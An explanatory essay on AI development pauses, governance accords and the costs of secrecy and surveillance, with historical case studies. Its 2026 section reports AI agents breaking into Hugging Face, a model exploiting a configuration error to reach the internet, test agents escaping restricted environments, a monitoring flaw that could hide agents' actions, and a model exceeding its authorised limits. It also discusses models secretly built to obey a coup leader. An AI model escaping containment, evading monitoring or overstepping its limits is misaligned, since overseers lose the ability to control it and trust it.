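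The pause delayed its leaders' research by several months in a very competitive field. It was fairly easy to monitor, because an academic who cheated could hardly publish the results. AI companies can profit from a result without publishing it, so this check would not work on them. It did not work on secret weapons programmes either. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was breaking its promise not to develop biological weapons.

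### When governments use AI to watch people

A government that already watches its citizens closely might find it easier to enforce limits on AI. But if it relies on AI to watch them, it also has a reason to want better AI.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this idea on facial recognition in China. They matched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software, and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers also collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from a database of news stories, and counted each firm's new software from official registrations.

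Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Something else, such as an economic boom, might have caused both. But the result was similar when unrest was predicted from local weather, which affects whether people gather but should not directly affect what the police buy.

They used the weather again to test whether the software suppressed unrest. If A is the amount of AI that the local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average, then their main estimate is

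effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × A

An increase of one standard deviation in A therefore reduces the effect by about a quarter. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result is less likely to reflect only better-run local governments. The estimate is not very precise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in this version, but at the 5% level after controlling for local wealth, population and tax revenue.

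The effect on suppliers matters more for self-limitation. Beraja and colleagues compared each firm's output before and after its first security contract from an area with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, firms had produced about 10 more software products (an increase of 48.6%), some of them for commercial customers. The firms had not been pulling ahead before they won the contracts, and they also did better than firms whose first contract in such an area came from another part of the government. They were also more likely to start exporting, but only 1% of firms with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021, so that result rests on very few cases.

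The study counts new products, most of them small improvements, and covers only one kind of AI. Firms may have hired people who would otherwise have advanced another kind. The researchers do not claim that repression is the main source of China's progress in AI. But their results make it harder to expect that a government will limit AI just because it can enforce limits. The police in the study did not want to slow facial recognition, and their purchases helped firms develop more of it.

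### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The pause lasted two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The run restarted |
| Summer, disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills and riskier training environments | The pause in riskier training lasted several weeks |
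| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and most other work with its most capable models | Training resumed after 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |

OpenAI's August pause followed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped a much wider range of work. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI had not known about and fixed before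 it resumed. Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI used these pauses to repair its defences, not to give up a capability. The pauses cost it money because it could not use its expensive chips. But 11 days is only 3% of a year, and OpenAI may have caught up on some of the work afterwards.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI was still pausing training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, reported several weaknesses on 22 October. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed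 all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more, since it could not sell the model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. But OpenAI still had the model and resumed frontier training three days after the report. The encryption discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December came from tests of unreleased models, so withholding a model from customers had not stopped either company from developing new capabilities.

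### Promises to pause

Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for this change. If the leading developer pauses for d months and its nearest rival is g months behind and keeps working, the date on which somebody first reaches the next capability moves back by only

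delay = min(d, g)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking within about a month. If that gap was Anthropic's lead, a six-month pause by Anthropic alone would have delayed the first such model by about a month. During the rest of the pause, Anthropic would have lost business without delaying the capability further.

However, the formula counts only the first developer to arrive. A pause can delay later developers longer, because they have no new model to distil and no hint about which methods work. The new policy also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic did pause some risky training that summer without having promised to stop all development, but the pause lasted only weeks.

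On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for the industry to coordinate its pace. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could help with verification, because they might see whether a training run had really stopped.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during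 training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to have a board committee review the results.

These measures would make accidents easier to notice, but none limits how capable a model may become or requires a company to stop training. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company also hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to offend a client.

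CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. These deadlines all fell after the meeting, so it could not show whether the companies would meet them. For now, the accord comes closest to rules that change little, at least for capabilities.

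### Rules on use in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates what people do with AI. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements, even as the technology kept advancing. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for others, 12 months later than planned. The law that postponed them also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

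Besides regulating how AI is used, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but may still train a larger one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act also exempts military systems and research on models that have not yet reached the market.

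China's rules likewise concentrate on services for the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI control what such services may produce, but exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. New rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable users' custom humanlike agents. This is a real loss for the companies, and officials can easily check compliance by opening the apps. But disabling an agent does not make the underlying model less capable, and people abroad can run Chinese open-weight models without following China's rules.

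## What do secrecy and surveillance cost those who adopt them?

A developer that does not trust its rivals to hold back can guard its own work more closely, but this slows the work, because rules that keep information from spies also keep it from colleagues, and people say less when they know somebody is watching. Economists have measured such harms in wartime America and in East Germany.

### Inventions under seal

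In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to keep a patent application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. Inventors under a secrecy order got no patent while it lasted, could not appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on about one in 25 wartime applications, for inventions such as radar, cipher machines and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all of them at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the sudden end of these orders to study their effects.

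Gross first compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the patent office had sealed. Firms with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. It was largest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without filing for patents. But large firms usually find it easier to rely on trade secrets, so Gross thinks the small ones probably did less research.

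Secrecy also seems to have deprived later inventors of one round of improvements, without suppressing the ideas permanently. A secret patent application filed in 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed hidden for only a few months. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between fields and years. The older patents mainly missed citations from inventions filed three or four years after them, and the gap then faded.

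To see whether secrecy also kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The catalogues cover only one company, and its competitors may have sold substitutes.

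The orders did keep the inventions out of public view. New terms from the secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the orders ended. This does not show that the inventions stayed hidden from spies, who do not publish what they learn.

Firms with government research contracts could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers, and Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later inventions that built on theirs. These firms also had a guaranteed customer, which might explain the result. Still, the finding suggests that secrecy does less damage when the people best able to use an idea can see it.

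### What East Germany paid

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) estimates the effects of Stasi spying by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. Such counties could have similar economies but different numbers of informers, because the Stasi recruited more heavily in some districts than in others. After German reunification, people in places where there had been more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves.

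*The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an early version of the study, also reported fewer patents per person, but the summary of the published paper does not mention patents. The evidence for harm to trust and incomes is therefore firmer than the evidence for harm to invention. The Stasi's informers reported on friends and neighbours who could not leave the country, which is very different from a laboratory logging who opens which file. The study is thus a better guide to the harm from watching a whole population for forbidden AI work than to the harm from watching a company's staff.

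The Stasi also stole technology for East German industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied a Stasi database of 189,725 items that informants in the West had sent between 1970 and 1989. They assigned each item to an industry by its keywords, then compared the flow of stolen information with changes in productivity, meaning an industry's output from a given amount of labour and equipment. Industries that received more information narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts over the next three years.

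The final version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates that without the espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. For example, an industry that was a third as productive as its Western counterpart would have been only 29% as productive. The 2017 version found a smaller overall effect, so the size of the estimate depends on choices in the analysis.

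Stealing Western technology led East Germany to do less research of its own. In the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper, industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents. This may have been a sensible saving, since those industries had less reason to invent what spies could get for them. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues instead that stealing technology required a secrecy that was incompatible with good research, and that the programme failed in the end. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it damaged research but count it as a success because productivity rose anyway. The stolen technology could help East Germany follow the West, but without inventing its own, East Germany had no obvious way to overtake.

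The Stasi's evaluators gave their top mark to only 2.8% of the items they graded, and most of the gain in productivity came from items of that quality. If a few secrets account for most of the loss, a developer could guard those strictly and leave the rest of its work fairly open.

### Why some secret programmes crawl

The physicist Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* describes how compartmentalisation slowed calculations for the atomic bomb. The army had sent young technicians to run the laboratory's calculating machines without telling them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, Feynman gave them a talk about the bomb. The technicians began to work at night and devised better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed. Feynman told the story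 decades later and may have embellished it, but he had managed the group himself.

Secrecy could also be dangerous. Feynman recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place, because nobody had told them what it was for. Some were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to send him to explain.

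In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons programmes suffered more from secrecy. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. In her account, these programmes depended less on equipment and germs than on know-how, which people pass on by working side by side. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so the researchers, production engineers and weapons designers had to keep consulting one another about problems, which is difficult in a covert programme.

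Soviet managers avoided links between institutes so that nobody would know too much. Production teams then struggled to make in bulk what a laboratory had made in small amounts. Staff also feared punishment, and some reported false results. On her account, the Soviet programme cost about $35 billion, yet its work on engineered germs, its main aim for two decades, never got beyond the exploratory stage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million trying to make biological weapons and failed. In a scholarly review of her book, Egert notes that the cult lost know-how when it moved its work out of Tokyo for security (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*).

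Secrecy was only one of several causes. Eden and colleagues point out that the Soviet programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, and that the American one did poorly because of weak coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. Central planning and shortages also held back Soviet factories that did no secret work. The comparison therefore cannot show how fast the same scientists would have worked without secrecy.

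Other secret programmes moved quickly. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and had a working bomb a little over two years later. In November 1954 President Eisenhower approved the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet defences, and Lockheed's secret workshop, the Skunk Works, was flying one by the following August. Kelly Johnson, who ran the Skunk Works, had a rule that a project should use only 10% to 25% as many people as a normal one.

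Los Alamos and the Skunk Works kept their work secret from outsiders but let people within the team talk to one another. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium, and Johnson put designers next to the workers who built the aircraft. Both projects also had plenty of money and support from the top, and could test their work and find out quickly if it failed. The Soviet biologists had money too, but they worked in separate institutes and had reasons to hide their failures.

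People are also more likely to write books about secret projects that moved fast than about those that didn't. The A-12, a secret stealth bomber for the US Navy, fell far behind schedule and went over budget, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 after spending billions of dollars. This happened partly because few independent analysts had the clearance to question the programme's optimistic reports.

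### What strict security would do to AI research

An AI laboratory could try to copy Los Alamos by isolating its best researchers from outsiders and letting them talk freely with each other. RAND's upper security levels also restrict what those researchers can share among themselves, and these internal restrictions are likely to waste the most research time. Teams that cannot see each other's results may repeat the same failed experiments, and a researcher who could spot the flaw in another team's method may never hear about that method.

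An isolated network slows research because researchers can no longer freely download public software libraries or use outside AI tools, and somebody has to check each new program before it comes in. Vetting also delays new recruits. In 2024 the US government took about eight months to process a typical new top-secret clearance, long enough for a recruit's knowledge of the latest methods to become outdated.

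The damage from checks depends on how quickly researchers would otherwise get results. If an experiment takes t hours and the checks add w hours, a team that has to see each result before planning the next experiment works at

speed = t / (t + w)

A team that adds two hours of checks to each eight-hour experiment works at 80% of its former speed. If its experiments take ten minutes, the same checks reduce its speed to about 8%. Teams can reduce the loss by running other experiments while they wait. But a laboratory in which AI agents run thousands of short experiments could not have people approve each one, and would need automatic checks or approval for whole batches.

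Nobody seems to have measured how much the stronger security levels would slow a frontier laboratory, and the figures in public debate are mostly illustrative. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a hypothetical 10% slowdown to explain why companies hesitate to tighten security, since a company that accepted the delay alone could lose ground to its American competitors. He argues that the country would still be better off if every company accepted it, because working at 90% of the speed and keeping the lead is better than letting a foreign government steal everything.

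Each company has a reason to wait for the others to tighten security first. It pays the full cost of its own security, but it may not lose any customers if a foreign intelligence agency steals from it. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove the disadvantage of acting before domestic competitors. But it would slow only American developers, so their lead over foreign ones would shrink even if nothing was stolen.

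The SL5 Task Force's plan is for companies to prepare early and apply the strictest rules only when they need them, which suggests that even the highest level of security may be practical. A company that designs a shielded data centre from the start does not have to stop work later to rebuild one. But early planning does much less to reduce delays between divided teams, and no company has yet shown that it can do frontier research under the full set of rules.

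### Speed against the chance of theft

A simple sum shows when a slowdown is worth accepting. Security pays for itself, in months of progress, if

(p₀ − p₁) × G > s × T

where p₀ is the chance of losing the lead to theft without the new measures, p₁ is the chance with them, G is the lead in months, s is the share of research speed lost and T is the period in months.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that security slows research to 80% of its former speed. A year of work then yields 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months less progress. If security also cuts the chance of losing a six-month lead from 60% to 20%, it saves an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months, which offsets the slowdown.

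The result depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of four months, about the lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models, the same cut in risk saves only 1.6 months, less than the developer loses to the slowdown. With a lead of a year, it saves 4.8 months. A developer far ahead of its rivals should therefore accept much more friction than one in a close race, but most of the leading companies are in close races.

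The comparison also depends on when the theft would happen. In the six-month example, the two options balance exactly if it would happen at the start of the year. If it would happen at the end instead, and the rival works at full speed throughout, security comes out slightly ahead. With security, the lead shrinks to 3.6 months and has an 80% chance of surviving, which gives 2.9 months on average. Without security, the full six months have only a 40% chance of surviving, which gives 2.4. Security does better in this case because the lead has already shrunk by the time a theft could erase it, so the theft would take less.

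A developer can also lose less time by protecting only its most valuable methods. If strict rules for those methods slowed the whole company by 5%, it would lose 0.6 months a year. The rules would make up for that delay if they cut the chance of losing a six-month lead by ten percentage points. The Stasi's ratings suggest that protecting a few secrets may bring most of the benefit, but a company has to guess in advance which ones they are.

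The formula covers only the race and leaves out the harm a thief could do with a stolen model, which is the main reason governments care about theft. It also treats every lost month as a drawback, though someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety would see a slower pace as a benefit.

### People on the outside

Strict protection of weights prevents most safety researchers who don't work for a developer from examining a model's inner workings or retraining it. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model questions will miss problems that they could find with this deeper access. Outside researchers can study open-weight models instead, but a model several months behind may not yet behave in the ways that worry people about the newest ones.

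The usual remedy is to bring evaluators inside, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do in September 2026. An evaluator can work on a guarded machine and report conclusions without taking the weights. However, evaluators need vetting, and each one is another potential insider threat. The company also decides whom to admit and what they may publish, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. A few approved teams are unlikely to replace hundreds of independent researchers who each choose their own questions.

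Secrecy also makes it easier to hide mistakes from the public. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. Decades later, after the report was released, a daughter of one of the men killed found that it described poor maintenance and gave no technical details of the equipment.

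Overseers with security clearances can examine material that the public may not see. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the NSA's telephone records programme, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed it to the press. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum. Cleared overseers need protection from dismissal and a right to find out which programmes exist. An AI regulator would also need its own technical staff, or it would have to take the developer's word for what a model can do.

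The few people who keep full access to a powerful secret model may gain a dangerous amount of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the head of a company or government could use such models to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation seizing power has always required. The leader might also have the models built to obey him secretly. Compartmentalisation would make this easier to hide, because fewer engineers could see the whole system. Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to have access to the most capable models, with rules and logs that cover senior executives too. This conflicts with keeping the number of authorised people small, so a developer has to accept somewhat more risk of theft to reduce the risk of abuse.

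If overseers miss something, an employee may have to report it. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It does not cover everyone who might notice a problem, and an engineer on a secret project may be unsure who is allowed to hear about one. Naming a cleared official to receive such reports would let employees speak without making the secret public.

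Secrecy and surveillance harm foreign researchers more personally. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A ban on foreign nationals would shut out many of them. Even without a ban, suspicion can drive people away. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

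The United States once lost an important scientist because of its own security measures. Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, though nobody proved that he had spied. The government restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile development.

A developer could judge each person separately instead of excluding whole nationalities. The US government already authorises some foreigners with rare skills to see particular secrets below the top-secret level. Background checks are slower and less certain for people who have spent most of their lives abroad, because investigators cannot easily interview their former neighbours or employers. The checks also do not stop a foreign government from putting pressure on a person's relatives at home, even if that person has a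 spotless record.
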